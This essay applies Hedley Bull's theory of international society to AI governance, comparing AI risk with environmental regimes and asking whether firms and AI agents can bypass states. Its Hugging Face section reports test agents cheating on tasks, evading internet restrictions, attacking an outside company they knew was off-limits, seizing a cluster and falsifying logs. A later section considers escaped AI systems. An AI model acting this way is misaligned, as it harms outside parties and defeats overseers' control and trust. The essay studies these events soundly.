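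The objection applies strongly to values that outsiders impose, but less to shared values in general. African governments led the campaign for international action against apartheid, which was a solidarist demand. Bull also noticed that some governments that demanded equality abroad mistreated minorities at home, and an absolute right of non-intervention protects those governments rather than their peoples. In 2000 African states gave their new African Union the right to intervene in a member country in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. No Western power forced them to. But when the Union proposed to send 5,000 peacekeepers to Burundi in December 2015, Burundi's government refused them, and the other members backed down the following month. If the Union's members would not overrule Burundi, states are unlikely to enforce a cap on AI against the United States or China.

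## Could care for AI risk become an institution, as care for the environment did?

Care for AI risk could become an institution of international society, but by late 2026 it was only about as far along as care for the environment had been shortly before 1972. Governments had noticed the danger and set up bodies to study it, but had not agreed that every state has a duty to control it. States worldwide took another twenty years to accept a duty to care for the environment, and accepting it has not stopped most of the damage.

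### Bull's doubts

In *This Endangered Planet* (1971), the American international lawyer Richard Falk argued that a world divided into states could not cope with pollution, population growth and the exhaustion of resources. Bull replied in chapter 12 of *The Anarchical Society* that the real obstacle was disagreement among people about who should make sacrifices, and that a world government would face the same disagreement. But he accepted that separate action by states would probably not be enough in the long run.

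Robert Falkner, in *Environmentalism and Global International Society* (2021), criticizes Bull for reducing environmentalism to a force hostile to states, one that would make the states system obsolete if it succeeded. States instead adopted much of the environmentalists' cause, and the system survived.

### How to recognise a new institution

Falkner and Barry Buzan set out a test in "The emergence of environmental stewardship as a primary institution of global international society" (2019). Environmental stewardship is their name for the duty to look after the natural world. In substance, they look for three kinds of evidence that such a duty has become an institution:

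1. States have stated a clear principle that applies to all of them.
2. They have created secondary institutions, such as treaties and agencies, that embody it.
3. The principle visibly shapes what states and others do.

The third is the most demanding. Floyd (2021), in *Security cooperation as a primary institution of western international society*, argues that policy has to match the talk, because if shared talk were enough, almost anything that governments discuss could count as an institution. Sacrifice is good evidence that a government cares about the principle, since a government that does only what it would have done anyway may not care about it at all.

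Falkner concedes that states did not adopt environmental stewardship to steady the balance of power or to keep international order from collapsing. Stewardship would therefore have trouble passing Basu-Mellish's preferred test of necessity, which counts only the minimum requirements of order. A duty to prevent severe loss of control over AI would pass more easily, since such a loss would threaten the society of states. But environmental stewardship does far better than this duty on Falkner and Buzan's test.

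### From campaigners to Stockholm

Nature lovers and scientists began to organise in the nineteenth century, but for decades they brought about little cooperation between governments. In 1913 delegates from 17 countries met in Bern and agreed to set up a commission to protect nature worldwide, but the First World War ended the project. The founders of the United Nations did not make the environment one of its main concerns.

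Public opinion on the environment changed in the 1960s. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) alarmed millions of readers about pesticides, and about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. Falkner (2021), in *The Emergence of Environmental Stewardship as a Primary Institution*, explains that an elite concern became a mass movement that could lose governments votes. The leading industrial countries first accepted a duty to protect the environment at home. Sweden founded a national environmental agency in 1967, and the United States followed in 1970. Sweden also proposed a United Nations conference on the environment, partly because pollution from British and German industry was acidifying its lakes.

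At that conference, in Stockholm in June 1972, 113 states declared that protecting the human environment was the duty of all governments. Falkner compares the conference to a constitutional moment and credits the United States with much of the leadership. The Soviet Union and most of its allies stayed away because of a dispute over East Germany's status. Many developing countries came but were suspicious. Brazil's government feared that rich countries wanted to stop poor ones from industrialising, and Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, asked whether poverty and need were not the greatest polluters. The declaration responded to these worries by affirming each state's right to exploit its own resources, as long as it did not damage the environment of others. In December the General Assembly created the UN Environment Programme and put its headquarters in Nairobi.

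### Rio, resistance and Paris

Over the next twenty years states agreed on many treaties, including ones on trade in endangered species, pollution from ships and hazardous waste. *The Globalisation of Environmental Stewardship*, a later chapter of Falkner's book, finds that such treaties both reinforced and reinterpreted the duty as it spread around the world. The main reinterpretation was "sustainable development", which a United Nations commission defined in 1987 as meeting present needs without leaving future generations unable to meet theirs. Poor countries could accept the duty in this form because it no longer required them to stay poor.

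According to Falkner, the duty was universally recognized by the time of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Governments there agreed on 27 principles. One holds that countries have common but differentiated responsibilities, so rich countries should do more to repair the damage because they had caused most of it and had more money. The summit also opened a framework convention on climate change for signature.

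The United States now became one of the main resisters. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign the biodiversity treaty at Rio, and his negotiators kept binding limits on emissions out of the climate convention. In July 1997 the Senate resolved by 95 votes to none that the country should not join a climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed that December, was such a treaty, and the United States never ratified it.

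Developing countries wanted rich countries to cut emissions first, but the US Senate wanted all countries to make cuts together. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 got round this dispute by letting each government choose its own target. Members must submit a target and update it every five years, but they have no legal duty to meet it. Just before the final session, the American delegation insisted on replacing "shall" with "should" in a sentence about rich countries' emission cuts, so that President Obama could join without the Senate's approval. Nearly every state joined the agreement.

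Falkner has grown more confident that environmental stewardship is an institution. *Global environmentalism and the greening of international society* (Falkner, 2012) still described environmental responsibility as emerging, whereas his 2021 book dates its adoption to 1972. Scholars may recognise such an institution only in retrospect, so any judgement about AI in 2026 has to be provisional.

### A duty without enough results

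In 2025 the world emitted about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, roughly 70 per cent more than in 1992, the year of the Rio summit. Falkner admits that international society has failed to reverse or even limit some of the worst damage, including the loss of species and tropical forests.

The duty may still have some effect. Hironaka argues in *Greening the Globe* that weak international institutions can change societies indirectly, by setting agendas, strengthening the people who already want change and spreading new ideas about what is normal. Her argument is plausible for climate. Before the Paris Agreement, the usual projections were for 3 to 3.5 degrees of warming by 2100, and in 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8 degrees under existing policies. Cheaper solar panels account for part of the improvement, but German and later Chinese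 subsidies helped to make them cheap, and concern about the climate was one reason for the subsidies. However, this kind of influence takes decades, which is a serious weakness if the danger from AI arrives in a few years.

### Why a narrow rule worked at Montreal

One environmental treaty did largely remove the danger it addressed. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 members decided to stop using them altogether. Countries have since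 phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

CFCs were much easier to control than carbon dioxide. Only a few chemical companies made them, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont could also earn money from substitutes. It had fought early restrictions, but after the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, it had reason to want foreign competitors under similar rules. In 1986 it endorsed international limits.

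The United States also expected to gain from cutting CFCs. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, later pointed out that the government's own estimates put the benefits far above the costs, even if the country acted alone. By comparable estimates, the Kyoto Protocol's costs to the United States would have been much greater than its benefits.

The treaty's designers gave other countries reasons to join. Members could not trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid the additional cost. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell.

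### After the second American withdrawal

Donald Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. He had withdrawn the country once before, and Joe Biden had reversed that in 2021. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that climate change was a "con job", and in January 2026 he announced that the United States would also leave the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved without opposition. He was rejecting the duty to address climate change, which a government can still accept even when it misses its targets.

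No other country had left the Paris Agreement by the time the United States' withdrawal took effect. In November 2025 the other members met in Belém, Brazil, without an official American delegation. They agreed to increase aid for adapting to climate change but did not agree on a plan to phase out fossil fuels. In September, China had promised to cut its emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. This was its first promise of an absolute cut, though many analysts considered the cut too small.

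The International Court of Justice strengthened the duty in July 2025, when it advised unanimously that states must prevent significant harm to the climate. Part of this obligation rests on customary law, so in the court's view a country can't escape that part by leaving a treaty.

American opposition still weakens the institution. In October 2025 governments were close to adopting a charge on greenhouse gases from shipping. The United States threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries that supported the charge, and members of the International Maritime Organization voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The institution has survived as a standard by which most governments still judge one another, but the United States has made it harder to turn that standard into rules that cost money.

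### Does AI meet the same criteria?

Care for AI risk does not meet the first criterion, a clear principle that applies to every state. The Bletchley declaration of 2023 is the nearest text, but it gives a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the developers of frontier AI, whereas the Stockholm declaration named all governments. The General Assembly's resolutions of 2024 encourage safe AI but do not specify what a state owes others if a company on its territory builds a dangerous system. Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control of AI came closer, but it was a remark to another leader and created no duty for other states.

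Governments also disagree about what they would be caring for. Falkner distinguishes the stable core of environmental stewardship (concern for the planet and responsibility for protecting it) from the surrounding ideas, which people keep disputing. Care for AI risk has no such core. A government can support "safe AI" while thinking mainly of biased hiring software or uncensored chatbots. These are reasonable concerns, but a duty that covers all of them equally would not require anyone to keep a frontier system under control.

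States have done better on the second criterion. In three years they founded national testing institutes, negotiated the Council of Europe's convention and created a United Nations scientific panel. Most of the new bodies produce knowledge or advice. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which is only regional.

AI does worst on the third criterion. The European Union gives up something for its rules, because companies have delayed several AI products there. But Europe has few frontier developers, so its governments give up less than Washington or Beijing would. Britain pays for one of the best testing institutes, which is useful but fairly cheap. The American chip controls have cost Nvidia a great deal, but they serve the rivalry with China. Neither the United States nor China is known to have made one of its own companies delay a frontier model for the sake of people in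 other countries.

### AI on the environmental timeline

| Step | Environment | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First specialist organisations | nineteenth century | about 2000 |
| Mass movement | 1960s | not yet |
| National agencies in leading countries | 1967–1970 | 2023 |
| Rival powers sign a joint warning | gradually, after 1972 | 2023 |
| Duty of all governments | 1972 | not yet |
| United Nations agency | 1972 | not yet |
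| Worldwide scientific panel | 1988, on climate | 2025 |
| Binding limit on a dangerous product | 1987, on CFCs | not yet |
| Universal recognition of the duty | 1992 | not yet |

Some of these steps have come in a different order for AI. It had a scientific panel before states accepted a duty to manage its risks, whereas the climate panel came 16 years after Stockholm. This is probably because experts and company leaders, rather than a mass movement, brought AI risk to governments' attention. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. DuPont said nothing comparable about CFCs in 1974. Company leaders can get a meeting with a president, but their warnings also give critics an excuse to dismiss the danger as advertising.

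Popular support is still limited. In October 2025, more than 100,000 people signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. That is a lot for such a specialised subject, but a tiny fraction of the number who take part in Earth Day. Few politicians have lost an election over AI.

Even if we generously treat Bletchley as the equivalent of Stockholm, the pace at which care for the environment developed would be much too slow for AI risk. At that pace, states would not universally recognise the duty until 2043 or reach an equivalent of the Paris Agreement until 2066.

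### How good is the comparison?

Frontier AI has few producers, which makes it more like CFCs than carbon dioxide. *Great powers, climate change and global responsibilities* concludes that a small group of powers causes a large share of environmental damage, with the United States and China the most important. Responsibility for frontier AI is even more concentrated.

This concentration would also make responsibilities easier to divide. The Senate objected to Kyoto because China had no binding target. If the countries with the most advanced AI had the heaviest duties, both the United States and China would have them. Developing countries could then accept lighter duties without giving either power an advantage over the other.

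But the comparison with CFCs fails on substitutes. DuPont could sell another chemical that kept food just as cold. Nobody can yet offer OpenAI or DeepSeek a product that does everything a frontier model does and is known to be safe. A limit on frontier AI would therefore take away capabilities that buyers want, much as early limits on fossil fuels did. Foreign scientists also can't detect secret training by measuring the air, as they can with CFC emissions.

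The military value of AI is a bigger problem. Falkner finds that environmental stewardship fitted well with diplomacy and international law, which both expanded to serve it, and met resistance from sovereignty and the market. It had little or no effect on the balance of power, war or great-power management. Governments mostly kept it away from their armed forces. At Kyoto, American negotiators obtained an exemption for emissions from multilateral military operations. A duty of care for AI could not avoid the military, because the model that writes a company's software may also be able to attack a rival's networks. It would therefore have to restrain the balance of power, war and great-power management.

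There is less agreement about the harm as well. By the late 1980s scientists could measure the missing ozone and explain the chemistry. Specialists on AI still disagree about whether a severe loss of control is likely, and the best evidence comes from tests and accidents that have so far caused limited damage. Under the precautionary principle adopted at Rio, which Stakeholder Forum counts among the most influential of the summit's 27 principles, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Montreal negotiators had in effect already followed this rule, since the treaty was signed before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Applied to AI, the principle supports cheap measures such as incident reports and outside testing. It is less helpful on a general pause, because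 a government that fears its rival can argue that falling behind would also be irreversible.

### What could shorten the decades?

A visible shock is the most obvious thing that could make care for AI risk an institution. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole. They could move this fast partly because they already had a forum for negotiating, under a framework convention on the ozone layer signed two months before the report. Governments that expect a serious AI accident could likewise agree on a text and a forum in advance. Waiting for the accident would be reckless, though, because the first severe loss of control might be irreversible.

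Domestic law could change what companies want. DuPont came to support international limits after years of regulation at home. If California, Europe and Australia each impose their own reporting rules on AI, developers may prefer a single international rule and may ask the US government to negotiate it.

Treaty design can save time as well. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every member without another ratification. They have always agreed by consensus, but the possibility of a vote discourages any single government from blocking a change. A treaty on AI training could let its members lower its thresholds in the same way when algorithms improve.

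Leadership by a powerful state will be harder to find. Falkner considers it essential to the environmental case, where the United States led first and resisted later. On AI, the United States began to reject global governance before states had agreed on any duty. If it changed course and settled terms with China, progress could be much faster, but other states might worry about being left out. Falkner told LSE that climate talks among the great powers caused such anxiety, because the rest of the world seemed likely to be asked only to ratify the result.

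Smaller states have one way to begin without the United States or China. In 2019 law students in the South Pacific started a campaign to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice. Vanuatu took up their idea, the General Assembly put the question to the court in March 2023, and the judges answered in July 2025. A majority of the Assembly could also ask what a state owes others when companies on its territory develop AI that might escape control, and neither power could veto the request. The answer would not be binding. Six years is a long time, but most of it went into winning over governments, and the court took 28 months. A favourable opinion would state a duty for every government, which the Bletchley declaration did not do.

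## Can firms and AI agents bypass a society of states?

Firms already develop frontier AI largely outside the reach of international institutions, but they can do so mainly because governments let them. A government that wanted to stop a company from training a model could cut off its chips, electricity or permits. It would have much less power over a model that anyone can download, and perhaps none over an AI system that had escaped human control.

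Bull assumed in his account of all five institutions that states hold the power that matters. Late in *The Anarchical Society*, he tested this assumption by asking what might replace the states system. One possibility was what he called a new mediaevalism.

### A new mediaevalism

In medieval Western Europe, no ruler was supreme over a territory and its people. A king shared authority with his vassals below him and the pope above him. Bull imagined a modern, secular version, "a system of overlapping authority and multiple loyalty", in a passage that Baaz quotes in *International Law in a "New Medievalism"*. In such a system, people in Glasgow might be so unsure whether they owed loyalty to authorities in Edinburgh, London, Brussels or New York that nobody could assume London came first.

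An AI company in San Francisco already answers to the state of California and the US federal government, and to the EU if it sells in Europe. But Baaz explains that Bull set a harder test, which was whether non-state actors were undermining governments' ability to control their own economies, politics and law. Bull thought it proved little that states were not the only important actors.

Bull examined five trends and thought none had gone far enough by 1977 to undermine the system of states. Regional integration would produce a larger state if it succeeded, so it threatened the system only if it stopped halfway and left it unclear who was sovereign. The break-up of states was similar, because most separatists wanted a state of their own. Guerrillas and terrorists had revived private violence, but many of them were also fighting to found a state. Transnational organisations such as multinational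 companies needed governments' permission to operate on their territory. The technological unification of the world brought people into contact without giving them a common outlook.

According to *Bull's Political Vision*, he also thought the states system had always been part of a wider system that included traders, missionaries and mercenaries, and he doubted that such actors mattered more, relative to states, than they once had. The history of the English East India Company supports his view. The company ruled much of India with an army at one time about twice the size of Britain's, yet it held its powers under a British charter, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

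Other scholars think the evidence has changed. Jörg Friedrichs argued in 2001 that all five trends had strengthened, and Baaz considers their growth since then almost exponential. *The Rise of a Neo-Medieval Order in Europe* rightly holds that the European Union's members have accepted a significant erosion of their sovereignty, though Britain was able to leave in 2020. Contributors to the volume that ends with *Bull's Political Vision* find that Bull was wrong to see nothing new in transnational forces. Yet governance by firms, cities and campaigners has expanded enormously without endangering the states system, which supports Bull's conclusion even if it weakens his reasons for it.

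Frontier AI is a harder test than most of these trends because governments may not know what a company has built until it has caused harm, as happened in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

While OpenAI was internally testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and data. Nobody had told them to attack the company. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, though under weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have.

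Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents that were stuck found ways to get online and leave messages other agents could read.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on this message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored. Most had already obtained the expected answers by cheating, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got them. The scorer did not check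 this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents noted that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised but went ahead, partly to help the others. One paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, and another told it to continue and gave it six minutes. The agents also divided up the work and developed rules for sharing resources, with commands such as HOLD and VETO, though the rules sometimes broke down into conflict. This was a crude form of order without a government, but it depended on OpenAI's computers. By the morning of 12 July many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and the attack subsided.

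Agents then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. A security alert exposed them on 19 July. Hugging Face had announced the breach three days earlier without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. The agents had taken a limited amount of private data.

The independent investigation is good evidence for the central week. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, took no payment from OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unedited transcripts. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and Fortune (2026) points out that it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. We mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account, which is not flattering, for what happened before and after. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*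 (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

### Models that only the company has seen

OpenAI never meant to release the model that drove most of the attack. Companies often use such models for their own research and testing, a practice called internal deployment. Most rules on AI apply only once a company offers a system to others, so they do not cover internal deployment.

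The first known message between the agents dates from 12 May, ten weeks before OpenAI told the public. OpenAI is not known to have told any government in the meantime. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish the details even afterwards. The US government may learn of the next such incident only if a company chooses to report it or a victim notices.

Ignorance inside OpenAI was also a problem. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what was happening.

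Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This is a useful start, but it relies on the companies' own assessments.

### Models that nobody can recall

After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the trained parameters, or weights, of the model responsible. It could do so because it had not published them. If it had, neither OpenAI nor the United States government could have recovered every copy.

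Governments have faced this difficulty with software before. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting messages, and it soon spread abroad. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition and investigated him for three years over PGP's export. When it dropped the case in 1996, people all over the world were already using the program.

A developer can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this with further training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 models with a single graphics chip and less than $200. Open release can help a country that is behind to balance against the leader, but it limits what either country can control afterwards. OpenAI expects that many models outside the company, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as the models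 that attacked Hugging Face.

Governments would still have some options. The largest models need expensive hardware, and a government can order data centres not to run a particular model. It can also forbid publication, since an open-weight developer has offices and staff like any other company. The US or Chinese government could therefore block the open release of models developed on its territory, but it would have to judge how dangerous a model was before outsiders had used it.

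### Agents without orders

The Medicare breach showed that an AI agent can intrude on a foreign government without orders from any state or company. Bull's institutions are poorly suited to such an actor, because diplomats cannot negotiate with it and threats of retaliation do not deter it. The government of the country where it runs may have had no more warning than the victim.

For now, though, the company that runs each of these agents can shut it down. The agents at Hugging Face were out of OpenAI's control for several days, but they were still running on computers that OpenAI could switch off. If an agent could copy itself to rented machines and pay for them, governments would have to find it before they could stop it.

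### What firms still need from states

AI companies are in a weaker position than the rivals of medieval kings were. Baaz observes that the medieval Church relied mainly on authority rather than power. In 1076 Pope Gregory VII excommunicated the German king Henry IV and released his subjects from their oaths, and enough princes turned against Henry that he had to beg for forgiveness at Canossa. AI companies have some power but hardly any authority of this kind, so almost no Californians would disobey their government if OpenAI told them to.

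AI companies also depend on things that governments control. The US government decides which countries may buy the best American chips. A large data centre cannot move, and it needs land, a grid connection and usually several permits. Companies sometimes build first and apply later. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI was running gas turbines at its data centre before it had an air-quality permit for them, and in July 2025 the county approved 15. The episode shows that local regulators can be slow, and perhaps reluctant to upset a large investor, but xAI still wanted the permit.

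China has shown most clearly that a state can rein in its technology companies. In November 2020, Chinese financial regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators shortly before. The sale would have been the largest in the world. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register their models. Chinese developers can publish powerful models for the whole world because Beijing allows it.

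Western laws are milder but carry penalties. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Such fines are small for these companies, but a public finding that a developer had hidden an accident would also hurt it with customers and investors. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the main threat to those laws comes from the federal government.

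The federal government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. AP reported that Trump presented it as a way for the companies to police themselves. He called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force.

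A president who asks companies for promises instead of giving them orders is in a stronger position than a medieval king bargaining with his barons, because companies, unlike barons, have no armies. Congress could turn the accord into law, with inspections and penalties. By Bull's test, then, most companies have not undermined the American government's ability to control them. The government has chosen not to use much of that ability, partly because it fears falling behind China.

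### Can firms restrain one another?

The companies did more than governments to slow frontier development in 2026. The pauses below followed incidents or worries about new models, and no government is known to have ordered them. Some involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
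| announced 18 August | OpenAI | reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | two weeks |
| until 28 August | OpenAI | its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | several weeks |
| announced 31 August | Anthropic | outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training tasks | several weeks for the training tasks |
| announced by 25 September | OpenAI | other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | until it had more safeguards |
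| reported 28 September | OpenAI | the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | no new date given |

Accounts differ on what led to OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got round its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, while AP linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Either way, the company gave up valuable time. But the pauses were short, and the company itself decided when each could end.

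In September some company leaders called for a more lasting arrangement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed first placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the industry's pace, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

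If the companies could organise a slowdown among themselves, they would do part of what Bull expected states to do. Medieval merchants sometimes managed something similar. The Hanseatic League, a confederation of merchants and trading towns around the Baltic and North Sea, expelled Cologne in 1471 for breaking ranks in a conflict with England. The city lost the League's trading privileges until it was readmitted five years later.

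AI companies have no comparable hold over one another. A developer that ignored an agreed slowdown would keep its chips and probably gain customers. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead. Agreements among competitors to hold back their products are also suspect under American antitrust law, so companies that wanted to coordinate might need the government's permission. An agreement among American companies would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

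Restraint among firms therefore cannot replace the society of states. One company can pause alone for a few weeks after a scare, but a lasting slowdown would need a government to penalise companies that broke it, and probably an understanding between the United States and China. OpenAI seemed to accept the need for government enforcement when it called on 9 September for mandatory national regulation. Voluntary pauses are still useful to governments because they show which kinds of work a company can stop and how quickly.

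### AI systems that no state controls

In the extreme case, AI systems could keep running against the wishes of every company and government. If they were powerful enough to dictate to states, they would threaten the first goal of international society, its own preservation. Bull did not foresee this case, and *Bull's Political Vision* notes that he refused to speculate about historically unprecedented alternatives to the states system.

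The Hugging Face agents came nowhere near such power, but OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the independent investigators, in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, called it a major one and possibly the last we get. Later warnings may be harder to interpret. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though on a small scale. Governments that exchanged agents' logs after an incident would therefore have to check that the logs were genuine.

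States that distrust one another have cooperated against actors that none of them controlled. When Somali pirates began seizing merchant ships in large numbers in 2008, the Security Council authorised action against them, and American, European, Chinese, Russian, Indian and Iranian warships all patrolled the region. These governments could cooperate without a common ideology because they all wanted safe shipping. The International Maritime Bureau counted 237 attacks by Somali pirates in 2011 and 15 in 2013, though armed guards on merchant ships also contributed to the decline.

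The navies that fought pirates had a much easier enemy than an uncontrolled AI system would be. Pirates had small boats and a known coast, and the navies could learn from early failures. Governments might also be tempted to use the system rather than stop it. For centuries European states licensed privateers to rob their enemies' ships, and they agreed to give up the practice only in 1856. A government that was losing the AI race might similarly shelter an escaped system in the hope of turning it against a rival. States have a common interest in stopping such a system, but given this temptation, they should promise one another in advance not to harbour it.
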